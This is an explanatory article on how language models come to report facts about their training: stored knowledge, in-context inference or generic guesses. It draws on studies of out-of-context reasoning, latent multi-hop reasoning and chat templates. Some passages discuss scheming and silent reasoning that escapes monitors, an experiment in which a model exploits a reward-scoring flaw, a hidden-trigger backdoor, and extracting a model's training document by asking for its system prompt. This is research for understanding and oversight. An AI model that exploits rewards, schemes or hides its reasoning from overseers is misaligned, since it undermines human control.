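# Stored knowledge versus in-context inference when models report facts about their training

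## Where a model's statement about its training can come from

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often make statements about their own training, including which company built them, when their training data end, and what kind of answers earned a reward. When such a statement is true, it may come from stored knowledge, which is information that the model retains from training and can use even when the prompt doesn't mention it. It may also come from in-context inference, in which the model draws a conclusion from text it can currently read. Or it may be a generic guess that is right because it holds for most AI models. All three often produce the same wording, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

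A model's weights and context window determine what it writes. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The context window is all the text the model can read while producing an answer, including its own earlier output. This text usually begins with a system message, which contains instructions and background that a developer places before the conversation and that users often don't see. Besides the user's question, it may also include tool outputs, such as search results or the contents of a file, and text added by the chat template, a software wrapper that formats the conversation for the model.

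### Four routes to one answer

An Anthropic help page lists January 2026 as the end of the training data for the company's model Claude Opus 4.7. If a user asks Opus 4.7 when its training data ends and it gives the same date, it could have reached that answer in at least four ways.

The model may recall the date from its weights. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pretraining), then on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning). Pretraining is an unlikely source of the date, because most documents about a model appear after its pretraining data ends. Fine-tuning is a more likely one. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) note that pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word of human documents, whereas later training with human feedback rewards it for accurate statements about itself. That later training is a very small share of the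 total, and they leave open how much new knowledge it adds.

Pretraining leaves a fainter trace of the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) derives a model's "current year" from the verb tenses it associates with different years. Across 13 models, the derived year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. So the weights encode roughly when the training data ends, but a pattern in verb tense doesn't show that a model can report that date when asked.

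Second, a model can read facts about its training in its system message. The April 2026 message for Opus 4.7, printed in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, gives the end of January 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. The November 2026 message for a later model, printed in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives the end of May. It also describes events from June 2026 and adds that "Claude knows about them only from this notice", so the developer itself distinguishes stored from inferred knowledge. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps use such a message at the start of every conversation, but updates to it do not apply to the API, which programmers use to reach the model directly. An outsider can therefore ask the same model the same question with and without the message.

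A model can also infer its cutoff from clues that don't state it. The Opus 4.7 message includes the current date, and a model that has learned how long developers usually take to release a model can count back from that date to estimate its cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's release date is an upper bound, since its weights cannot contain anything later. Clues can also mislead a model, because users of Anthropic's apps can switch models mid-conversation, and an earlier message may contain a cutoff that is correct for a different model.

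A model can also infer other facts about its training. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) gives the example of a model inferring that its developer used RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer). The model reasons that systems trained with RLHF produce answers that match human preferences, that its own answers match them, and that it was therefore probably trained with RLHF. The paper wrongly labels this step *modus ponens*. The argument runs backwards from an effect to one possible cause, and fine-tuning on well-behaved example answers could produce the same effect. The guess is still reasonable, and it requires no stored fact about this particular model.

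The remaining source is a generic guess. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compares the cutoffs that models report with the ones their developers publish, and the same few reported dates recur. Its table lists October 2023 as the reported cutoff for six models from five companies (Amazon, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI), though the paper's text gives November for one of them, xAI's Grok-4. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o has a published cutoff that matches. xAI gives November 2024 for both of its models, and the other three companies give no date. September 2021 also recurs. It is correct for GPT-3.5 Turbo but almost three years too early for OpenAI's later gpt-oss models.

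One explanation is that training text contains many older chatbots' descriptions of themselves, and a model with no date of its own repeats a date that is common in those descriptions. Pęzik and colleagues did not test this, and for the larger gpt-oss model they suggest over-cautious fine-tuning or poor self-assessment as explanations. Either way, a correct answer of "October 2023" does not by itself show that the model has any knowledge about itself.

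Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found a similar pattern in a more controlled setting. They asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback, and compared the predictions with measured rates. The correlation was 0.24 when models saw the exact test questions, and 0.28 when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general". Asking models about themselves did not make the predictions more accurate, so the self-descriptions were mostly descriptions of AI assistants. A model could predict its own behaviour this poorly and still have memorised its training cutoff date.

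A model might find its cutoff by checking how far its memory of events goes, but some answers clearly come from elsewhere. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dated US financial facts to find the quarter in which their accuracy dropped. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B reports a cutoff of December 2023, the same date Meta gives, but its accuracy on these facts dropped to about chance after the middle of 2021. Pęzik and colleagues, who used news questions, found the last drop in September 2023. Both dates are earlier than the one the model reports, so that date must have reached the answer in some other way. It may have come through fine-tuning or through text around the question, and we can't tell which just from the date being correct.

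### Telling the routes apart by changing one thing

An intervention would settle whether a model's statement about its training comes from stored knowledge or in-context inference. The model's answer is a function *A*(*w*, *c*) of its weights, *w*, and everything in its context window, *c*.

- The answer depends on storage if it changes when the training changes and the prompt stays fixed: *A*(*w*₁, *c*) ≠ *A*(*w*₂, *c*).
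- The answer depends on context if it changes when the prompt changes and the weights stay fixed: *A*(*w*, *c*₁) ≠ *A*(*w*, *c*₂).

A model's output is partly random, so "≠" means a difference in how often each answer appears over many runs. The change in training must also concern the reported fact. A generic guess is also learned in training, from text about AI systems, but it would stay the same if this model's own data had ended a year earlier.

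| How the model got the date | Training supplies a different date, prompt unchanged | Clues disappear from the prompt, weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Answer changes | Answer stays |
| Reading the system message | Answer stays | Answer changes |
| Deduction from other clues in the prompt | Answer usually stays | Answer changes |
| Generic guess | Answer stays | Answer stays |

Experimenters change a single fact in a large model by fine-tuning it rather than retraining it from scratch. They often use synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model on generated documents written as if a chosen claim were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim (news articles, textbooks, academic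 papers), proposes ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. The researchers mix 40,000 of these with 40,000 ordinary web documents, partly to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations, and train on the mixture as in pretraining. They also tried putting the same claims in a system message without changing the weights, so the study covers changes to both stored knowledge and context. The claims concern subjects such as oven temperatures and the law of gravity. The same procedure could be used for a claim about the model's training, but the results may not carry over.

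Changing the prompt is much easier. Qian and colleagues asked models to predict past financial figures. Each possible value appeared in two answer options, one with the words "I already know the outcome" and one as a prediction of something unknown. When the researchers added an instruction to answer as if it were an earlier date, the share of answers in which OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The weights were the same throughout, so the added context changed whether the model claimed to know the outcome but had little effect on its ability to pick the right figure.

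That alone does not prove that the figures came from storage. Better evidence is that, under the same instruction, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time on facts from before its measured knowledge boundary and 39% of the time on later ones, where chance is about 27%. The effect on claims to know the outcome varies by model, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 these claims rose from 37% to 46%. The facts are about the economy, but "I already know the outcome" is close to a statement about what training covered, and one line of text nearly eliminated that claim in GPT-5.

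Changing only the training or only the prompt can mislead when both supply the same date. For example, Opus 4.7 may well have January 2026 in its weights, and in Anthropic's apps the date is also in the system message. Either source could still produce the answer without the other, so removing the date from the message would show no effect, and neither would changing the training. The table lists the same result for a generic guess. Testing each version of the weights with each version of the prompt avoids this problem.

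Most answers depend on both sources. To use a line in its prompt about a "knowledge cutoff", a model relies on training to process English, interpret the term and treat the name Claude as referring to itself. Recall also depends on the prompt, if only for the question that triggers it. Berglund and colleagues write that essentially all reasoning by language models draws to some degree on information outside the prompt. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a particular piece of information, here the date, was stored or inferred than to ask this about the whole answer.

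The definition of stored knowledge requires only a causal link between training and the answer. Some researchers set a stricter requirement for introspection. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) recounts an argument that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the model can learn something about itself that outsiders cannot. Stored knowledge does not require privileged access, so a cutoff date learned from documents counts as stored even though anyone could have read the same documents.

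### Reasoning that leaves no steps to read

Out-of-context reasoning falls between plain recall and reading from the prompt. Berglund and colleagues describe it as the ability to recall facts from training and use them when the prompt is not directly related to them. In their more exact definition, a model reasons out of context if a training document *d* influences its output on a prompt *x*, where the connection between *d* and *x* is not obvious and takes real understanding to see. This is also a definition by intervention, because a footnote adds the assumption that the model would not have given the same answer without training on *d* or on another document with the same information. In their experiments, they train models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, then test whether the models can behave like those chatbots with no description in the prompt.

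*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer by a co-author of the 2023 paper, instead defines out-of-context reasoning by where the reasoning happens. A model reasons out of context when it reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning does not appear in the context window. Evans gives the example of a model asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts inside a single pass through its network. If it first writes that Swift was born in 1989, reaching the same answer counts as in-context reasoning.

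The 2023 definition depends on where the information came from, and the 2026 one on whether the reasoning steps are visible. They mostly agree in practice, because Berglund and colleagues also bar the model from writing out its reasoning. They differ when all the premises are in the prompt and the model combines them without showing the steps. If a prompt gives a release date and the usual delay between cutoff and release, and the model names a cutoff at once, Evans's definition covers the case but the 2023 one does not, because no training document supplied the facts. For questions about training, it is more useful to require both that the model draws a conclusion from things it learned in training and that neither those things nor the reasoning steps appear in the context window. Repeating a memorised cutoff date meets neither definition, because it requires no reasoning. Reasoning and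 memory are hard to tell apart in practice, and Evans concedes that researchers often do not know for sure which one they are looking at.

### Knowing that the facts are about oneself

A model can store a fact about its training and still be unable to use it, because it does not connect the fact with itself. Berglund and colleagues explain this with an example adapted from philosophy, in which Brad Pitt wakes up with extreme amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He learns things about Brad Pitt but lacks self-locating knowledge, because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that Pitt must take a daily medication for a severe health issue, he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Pitt.

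Their definition of situational awareness has three parts: the model knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, it can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and it holds both pieces of knowledge as knowledge about itself. They speculate that pretraining alone might supply the third part, because most of a model's training text comes from American websites of the 2020s. This is a tiny and peculiar sample of everything people have written, and it makes sense if the reader is a language model.

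In deployed systems, the prompt often identifies the model. The system message for Opus 4.7, for example, includes the model's name. Suppose the weights contain the sentence "Claude Opus 4.7 has data up to January 2026" but no information identifying the model as Opus 4.7. The model then reports its data cutoff correctly only when the prompt includes its name. By the test above, the answer depends on context, even though the date is stored in the weights. An experimenter who deletes the whole system message would miss this, and would have to remove the name and the date from the message separately to detect it.

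### Why the source matters for scheming

Scheming means that a model feigns good behaviour to protect its own aims. To do this deliberately, a model needs facts about its situation, such as whether it is in a test, what the test rewards and whether training will alter it afterwards. Researchers can put those facts in the prompt and observe how the model acts on them, but this doesn't show whether the model would have known them without being told, and a real scheme would need that knowledge from somewhere. Teaching the facts by SDF removes them from the prompt, but the experimenter has still supplied them, and ordinary training might not have. The source of the facts also affects what a developer can do about scheming. Deleting a clue from the prompt doesn't remove a fact stored in the weights, and as Berglund and colleagues point out, humans could monitor a model that writes out its reasoning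 far more easily than one that reaches the same conclusion silently.

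## How facts about training are stored in the weights and recalled

A model can be trained on the same sentence hundreds of times and still be unable to use the information in it. Berglund and colleagues found this in their 2023 experiment with fictitious chatbots. Their models are long out of date, but the experiment shows some of the conditions that training has to meet before a model can recall a fact, and later studies kept much of the design.

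### The fictitious chatbots

The training documents described seven chatbots, each with a single behavior, but gave no examples of their responses. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The other four respectively give a wrong answer, the antonym of an adjective, a name found in the input, and the sentiment of the input. Each test prompt named one chatbot and asked it a question, and the model scored a point if it answered as that chatbot would. For Pangolin, the model had to reply in German even though the prompt didn't mention German.

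In the first version of the experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each description. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% without this training, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring. When they had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 different ways ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), accuracy rose to 17%. They also varied the share of paraphrases while keeping the amount of data fixed. Accuracy was about 0% with no paraphrases, and it exceeded the score of the model without this training once paraphrases made up a tenth of the data.

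They did not establish why paraphrasing helps. A likely reason is that a model can predict 300 copies of a sentence by memorising its wording, which doesn't work for 300 paraphrases that share only the fact. The same reasoning would explain why SDF uses thousands of varied documents about one claim.

Larger models also did better. The researchers added three more chatbots to the training data, this time with examples of their habits, to teach the model that descriptions predict behaviour. With one of the test prompts, accuracy on the original seven chatbots was then 10% for the smallest GPT-3 model and 37% for the largest. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. The largest model gave Quokka's fixed sentence almost every time but almost never answered in German. Smaller models also did worse when the description was in the prompt, so part of the gain came from larger models being better at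 the tasks, not from better recall.

To answer a question about training, a model usually has to state a fact, which is easier than acting on it. When Berglund and colleagues asked models what a chatbot does, in wordings absent from training, even the smallest models reached the best possible score given enough data. So the 17% understates how much the weights stored. A model might likewise be able to report that training rewarded flattery without showing this knowledge in its behaviour.

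Recall can also fail when a question reverses the order in which the training text gave the information. After training on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model didn't produce Smith's name when asked who was mayor of Icardsville in 2014. If this holds for facts about training, a model that has only read sentences giving its name first and its cutoff date second could answer "When does your data end?" but fail on "Which model has data up to January 2026?" Failing one question is therefore weak evidence that a fact isn't stored.

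Real training text also contains outdated and false statements about AI systems. In a second experiment, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the training data also included an unattributed description that agreed with one of the outlets. The model then had to describe the remaining 20. When the unattributed descriptions had agreed with the outlet TechNews 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's version in 92% of cases, compared with 60% when they had agreed with each outlet equally often. Models can thus learn which sources are more reliable, provided that the training data contain something to check them against.

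The third experiment is the closest to scheming. The researchers took a small Llama model trained on the chatbot descriptions and applied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well. The prompt asked for a film review. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a reply in German earned 10 more. After 500 training steps, a model that had read about Pangolin was replying in German 88% of the time, and its average reward reached 9.16. A control model, trained on the same data without the Pangolin descriptions, never found the German bonus and stayed at about 0.95. The stored fact led the first model to this flaw in the scoring, but the fact concerned Pangolin's habits rather than the reward, so the model could exploit the flaw without knowing how the scoring worked.

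### Combining facts that training stored separately

Some questions about training require two stored facts. To say when its data ends, a model may have to recall which model it is and then that model's cutoff. It can easily do this in writing, one step at a time, but whether it can do it without writing out the steps has been an open question since the chatbot experiment. In that experiment, Berglund and colleagues also tried prompts that replaced the name Pangolin with "Latent's AI assistant", while separate training documents stated that the company Latent had released Pangolin. The best model averaged 9% on these prompts.

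Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, looked for the cause of such failures. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. To teach the models to combine facts, the training data included the combined question and its answer for 450 such pairs. For another 243 pairs, it contained only the separate facts. The models recalled each fact in these 243 pairs and mostly answered the combined questions correctly when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

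The order in which the facts were stored may have caused the failure. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and if the fact about Hay's birthplace is in an earlier layer than the fact about Russ's marriage, the model retrieves Hay's name too late to look up the city. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained facts about marriages into the lower layers of a Llama model and facts about birthplaces into higher ones, but accuracy stayed at chance.

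The model could combine the facts when both had been in the same training document or when both were in the prompt. It could also combine them when only the first fact was invented (a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala) and the second came from pretraining (who created Scala). It then answered about 20% of the combined questions directly. It could recall the pretraining fact about 65% of the time, so it succeeded in roughly a third of the cases where it had both facts.

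Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from the middle term. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to produce "Hay" as an output. To find the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing out the intermediate step, the network must use "Hay" as an input, and the internal representation it learned for output may not work for that.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found something similar in a small model that they trained from scratch on symbols. The model learned every individual fact and a sample of two-step combinations. It could handle new combinations if their second fact had already been used as a second step in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued. When the model recalled an individual fact, the lower layers found the answer by layer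 5 of 8, and the upper layers only converted it into a word. The upper layers therefore never learned to look up facts that appeared only on their own, although the second step of a combination takes place in those layers.

The way a fact appears in training may matter as much as whether it appears. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this with 100,000 invented people, each with attributes such as a birthday, an employer and a closest friend. Their models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy but scored close to 0% on questions such as when a person's closest friend was born. When pretraining also included statements that combined facts about some of the people, accuracy on new questions about those people rose to as much as 76%, but it stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone else. The models were small by current standards,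 with at most 774 million parameters. Karmim and colleagues argue, but did not show, that larger ones would behave the same way.

Large models do much better on facts about the real world. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt built questions from chains of facts that models already know. One question was who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

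These scores depend partly on how much text the model reads before it answers. Gemini scored 60% when the question was followed by meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, and 46% without it. An earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve*, found that filler also raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on maths problems from 45% to 51%. The model apparently uses the extra positions for further computation, although they contain no readable reasoning. Gemini's hidden reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it. He concedes a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned anyway.

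Newer models have surpassed these figures. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, September 2026) compares two OpenAI models on 24 homemade questions. One question is about a city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The versions below identify the city less and less directly.

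| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five steps when one of the facts is fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, with 20 to 50 runs per question, but the gap between the models is too large to be noise.

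The improvement may come from a change of design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped model, which runs text through some of its layers more than once. That would let it look up a fact in a layer it has already passed. When Zhang and colleagues looped their small model, it succeeded on the combinations it had failed on before. But *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) reports that a plain looped model still fails on such combinations when its training includes only two or four two-step sentences per fact. In response to the press reports, OpenAI researchers said they had limited Astra's use of looping. According to Subramani, the company attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model. Subramani finds this explanation unsatisfying because some specific mechanism must allow the extra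 steps.

None of these questions were about a model's own training. Greenblatt's and Subramani's are about facts that appear in many contexts in pretraining text, which would help a model combine them. A fact about a new model's training is more like the invented facts of Balesni and colleagues, because it is recent and probably comes from fine-tuning on a narrow set of documents. If fine-tuning teaches a model its name in one set of documents and the cutoff that goes with that name in another, their result suggests that the model might not connect the two unless it writes out the name first. Documents that give both together would avoid the problem. No one seems to have run this test on a looped model like Astra.

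### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning often does something simpler than adding something like a database entry for each new fact. They repeated several earlier experiments in which models reach conclusions that no training example states. In one, a model trains on many choices between a risky and a safe option, always picking the risky one. It afterwards describes itself as risky, although the options in the data were not labelled as risky or safe.

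They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If *x* is what enters a part of the network and *h* is what that part normally produces, the add-on changes the output to

*h*′ = *h* + *BAx*,

where *B* and *A* are small trained matrices. In principle the added term could point in a different direction for every input. Wang and colleagues measured it at 40 positions, half of them in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. It pointed along almost the same line every time, so that

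*BAx* ≈ *c*(*x*)*v*,

with one fixed vector *v* and a strength *c* that varies with the input. Researchers call such a *v* a steering vector, because adding it steers the model towards some concept. For a model trained to choose safely, the words most closely associated with *v* included "cautious" and "lowering", along with terms for reduction in Chinese and Kannada.

To check that the vector was responsible for the effect, they also trained a steering vector directly, without LoRA. It did as well as the LoRA add-on or better on every task but one, discussed below. They conclude that the model already has a general concept of risk, which many of its circuits use, and that fine-tuning only amplifies it. That would explain why the effect extends to questions far removed from the training data.

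A model that says it is risky after being trained to favor risk is correct, and by the causal test in the previous section its answer depends on training. But if fine-tuning strengthened the concept of risk in all contexts, "risky" may have become a more likely answer to many questions, including questions about other AI systems, without the weights containing any record that training rewarded risk. Asking the same model to describe a different AI system would help to distinguish this general shift from stored knowledge about its training.

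A cutoff date is a different sort of fact, because strengthening a general concept of "January 2026" everywhere would spoil other answers. Two of the other tasks are closer to this case. In one, the model sees distances between real cities and a place called only "City 12345", and works out which city that is. Wang and colleagues added the vector only where the code name appears. The vector ties an unfamiliar name to something the model already knows, and fine-tuning might tie a model's name to a date in the same way, though they didn't test this. Retraining from a different random start gave vectors that had the same effect but little resemblance to one another, so an outsider looking inside the network for a stored fact can't rely on it having a standard form.

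The exception was a task with a hidden trigger. Gemma was trained to choose the risky option when the prompt contained a certain phrase and the safe option otherwise. It learned this almost perfectly, and a single vector, always added at the same position, was enough to produce the behavior. But when the researchers tested whether it could report having such a trigger, both the LoRA and the steering-vector versions did worse than the original model. Gemma could follow the rule it had learned without being able to describe it. This isn't a general limit, since an earlier study had more success with a different model.

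### When the fact is already in the prompt during training

The facts discussed so far are stated or implied in training documents. Many other details of a model's training appear in the prompts it trains on. A system message might give the model's name and the date, and a coding task might explain how the tests work. These details appear repeatedly during training, so one might expect the weights to absorb them.

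Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found evidence against this. They wrote 75 pieces of invented news, with five questions about the consequences of each. In one item, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*)·*y*, and one of the questions is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is (28). Fine-tuning on the news alone worked poorly, far worse than putting the news in the prompt. It worked better to have the model write questions and answers with the news in its prompt, then fine-tune it on those without the news.

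Park and colleagues then added a short exchange stating the news before each question and answer in the training data. The questions and answers stayed the same, but the model learned almost nothing. This happened with models of every size they tried and with other kinds of study material. They call the effect contextual shadowing.

Park and colleagues suggest that when a model can predict an answer by reading a definition in the context, training does little to store the fact in the weights. Training reduces a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct next word. The resulting push on that word's score, before scores are converted to probabilities, is proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose a model has not learned what addiplication means and gives the correct answer, "28", a probability of 0.05. Then 1 − *p* is 0.95. If the definition appears a few lines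 earlier, the model can work out the answer and may give "28" a probability of 0.99, which reduces 1 − *p* to 0.01. Park and colleagues did not measure these corrections, but their interpretation fits the near-total loss of learning.

If the same thing happens in the training of commercial models, a detail that is in every training prompt could guide the model's behaviour throughout training and still be stored poorly. This is an inference, since the experiment used invented news and ordinary fine-tuning. Another reason to expect poor storage is that developers often calculate the penalty only on the assistant's replies, as Park and colleagues did, so the model never has to predict the text of the system message. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the model's answers without training it to reproduce the prompt.

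The inference is weaker when some training prompts leave out the detail but the correct answer still depends on it. The model then has to get the detail from the weights, so training again favors storing it. Training on replies that quote the detail in many different settings might also leave a trace in the weights. A model can also learn the effects of an instruction without storing the instruction. After training on thousands of prompts that ask for short answers, it may give short answers by default and have no memory of the request.

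For scheming, this would mean that a model could exploit a scoring rule stated in every training prompt and afterwards be unable to say what the rule was. It could honestly answer "I don't know" about its training despite having used the information many thousands of times. The effect also matters for long documents. Park and colleagues point out that a textbook often defines a term once and then uses it for many pages, and those later uses may teach a model little about the definition. Many short documents that each introduce the fact should work better than one long document that keeps referring back to it.

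### The document that Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced

In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model that gave outsiders a chance to study recall of a fact that no experimenter had planted. Richard Weiss wrote on the forum LessWrong that he asked the model for its system message on the day it was released. Some replies listed a section called "soul_overview". When Weiss asked for that section, the model produced a long, carefully written text about the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

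The text had three obvious explanations. It might have been in the context window, since Weiss had asked for the system message. The model might have made it up. Chatbots do invent system messages when asked for them, and a model that has read a lot about Anthropic could write a convincing statement of the company's views. Or the model might have been recalling a document from its training.

Weiss first asked for the same passage ten times. The replies were nearly identical, and the main difference was one missing parenthesis. This was good evidence that the model hadn't invented the passage, because a model's output is partly random and an invented text of that length would normally come out differently each time. Weiss then recovered the rest of the document piece by piece. Several copies of the model continued the text in parallel from the same point. If enough of them agreed on a continuation,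 Weiss added it to the prompt and repeated the process.

Agreement of this kind can't show whether a model has memorised a text or is copying it from a hidden system message, because either would produce the same words every time. It is also no evidence against invention if a user has turned the randomness off, because the model will then invent the same text on every run. The parallel method has another weakness, because each new piece begins from text already in the prompt. By the tenth page, the model has nine pages of style and argument to imitate, and copies of the same model may well imitate them in the same way.

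Two other details suggested that the model was recalling the text rather than copying it from a hidden message, though neither ruled out a hidden message. Weiss could work through the API, where Anthropic's published app messages don't apply, although an outsider can't exclude text that a company adds on its own servers. The reproduction was also slightly imperfect. Models usually copy text in their context window exactly, but they tend to lose an occasional phrase when recalling text from memory.

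In early December Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning (training on example text, as opposed to trial and reward). Askell added that the versions people had extracted weren't always accurate but were mostly faithful. This ruled out the possibility that Claude had invented the text, and it established that the document was used in training, which sampling could not show. The prompt could still have contained a hidden copy too, but training was enough to explain how Claude reproduced the text.

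Anthropic then published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. It is longer and revised, so outsiders can't use it to check the extracted text word for word, but the two share much of their substance. Opus 4.5 came out two months before the constitution did, so it can't have learned the text from public web pages. A model with later training data could have, so even a perfect recitation of the constitution would be much weaker evidence of what its developer did.

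The model wrongly presented the document as part of its system message, when it was repeating text from its weights. It had stored the words well enough to reproduce pages of them, but it did not correctly identify training as their source. A user who trusted the model's label would have mistaken a clear case of stored knowledge for in-context inference.

The case also loosely fits contextual shadowing, under which a document that appeared only in training prompts should be hard to recite. Askell's mention of supervised learning suggests that the model was trained to predict the text itself, which would explain how the model could reproduce so much of it, but Anthropic hasn't published the details.

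## How a model works out facts about its training from the prompt and tool outputs

Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly attributed a memorised document to its system message. The mistake is understandable, because real system messages often describe the model that receives them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) prints one from September 2026, which gives the model's name and a reliable knowledge cutoff of the end of June 2026. It also states that Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.1, which only approved organisations can use. If the two products run on identical weights, the weights can't determine which product the model is running as, so it has to get the name from the context.

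Developers also update these messages without retraining the model. Anthropic's message for Claude Opus 5 listed Fable 5.1 among the latest models on 30 October 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Opus 5 could therefore correctly name Anthropic's newest models on both dates, although its training data ends in May. According to the same message, a safeguard may have redirected a question from Fable to Opus 5, so the model can explain to a user who chose Fable why Opus is answering.

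For each current model, Anthropic publishes only one version of the system prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. If a fact isn't in that version, the model may still have read it in an unpublished one.

The November message for Opus 5 gives a name and a cutoff but doesn't describe how Anthropic trained the model. To say anything about that, the model has to combine the message with other information.

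### Lines that a chat template adds

Many chat templates add a default system message when the programmer doesn't write one, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains. The default for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", which helps the model answer questions such as "Who are you?"

Qwen-3 has no default message naming its creator, yet it identifies its creator correctly. That is fairly good evidence that it stores the answer. Qwen-2.5 may store it too, but it does have such a message, so its correct answers could come from there.

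Other templates add dates. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 shows a system message with the line "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023", followed by the current date. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user yuchenlin pointed out in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default* that a template update had started adding both lines to every prompt. Llama-3.3-70B reports a cutoff of December 2023, although its knowledge of financial facts runs out much earlier. It could have read the date in a line like this.

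*Chat template differs from OpenAI's. Is it expected?* prints the fuller description that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models get from their template. The description includes a cutoff of June 2024, the current date, and a statement that the model is ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. The developer is correct, but ChatGPT is the name of OpenAI's chat product, so a gpt-oss model that repeats this statement gets its own name wrong.

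Pęzik and colleagues nevertheless found that gpt-oss models reported a cutoff of September 2021. Either the prompts in that benchmark lacked the cutoff line or the models didn't use it. We can't tell which without the exact text the models received.

The table shows what the default text in several templates reveals. The K2-Think entry comes from *K2-Think / chat_template.jinja*, published by MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. The entry for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from its model card, *Kimi K2.5*.

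| Model | Name or developer | Knowledge cutoff | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | Both | No | No |
| Qwen-3 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 | No | December 2023 | Yes |
| gpt-oss | ChatGPT, OpenAI | June 2024 | Yes |
| K2-Think | Both | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5, since 29 January 2026 | No | No | No |

The dates that chat templates insert into prompts are sometimes wrong. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a Llama user complains in November that the template always gives 26 July 2024 as today's date. A model that estimates its cutoff by counting back from that date would start about four months too early. Hosts can also change a template's stated cutoff without changing the weights. In *Update chat_template.jinja*, baseten-admin changed it to January 2024 by replacing one line.

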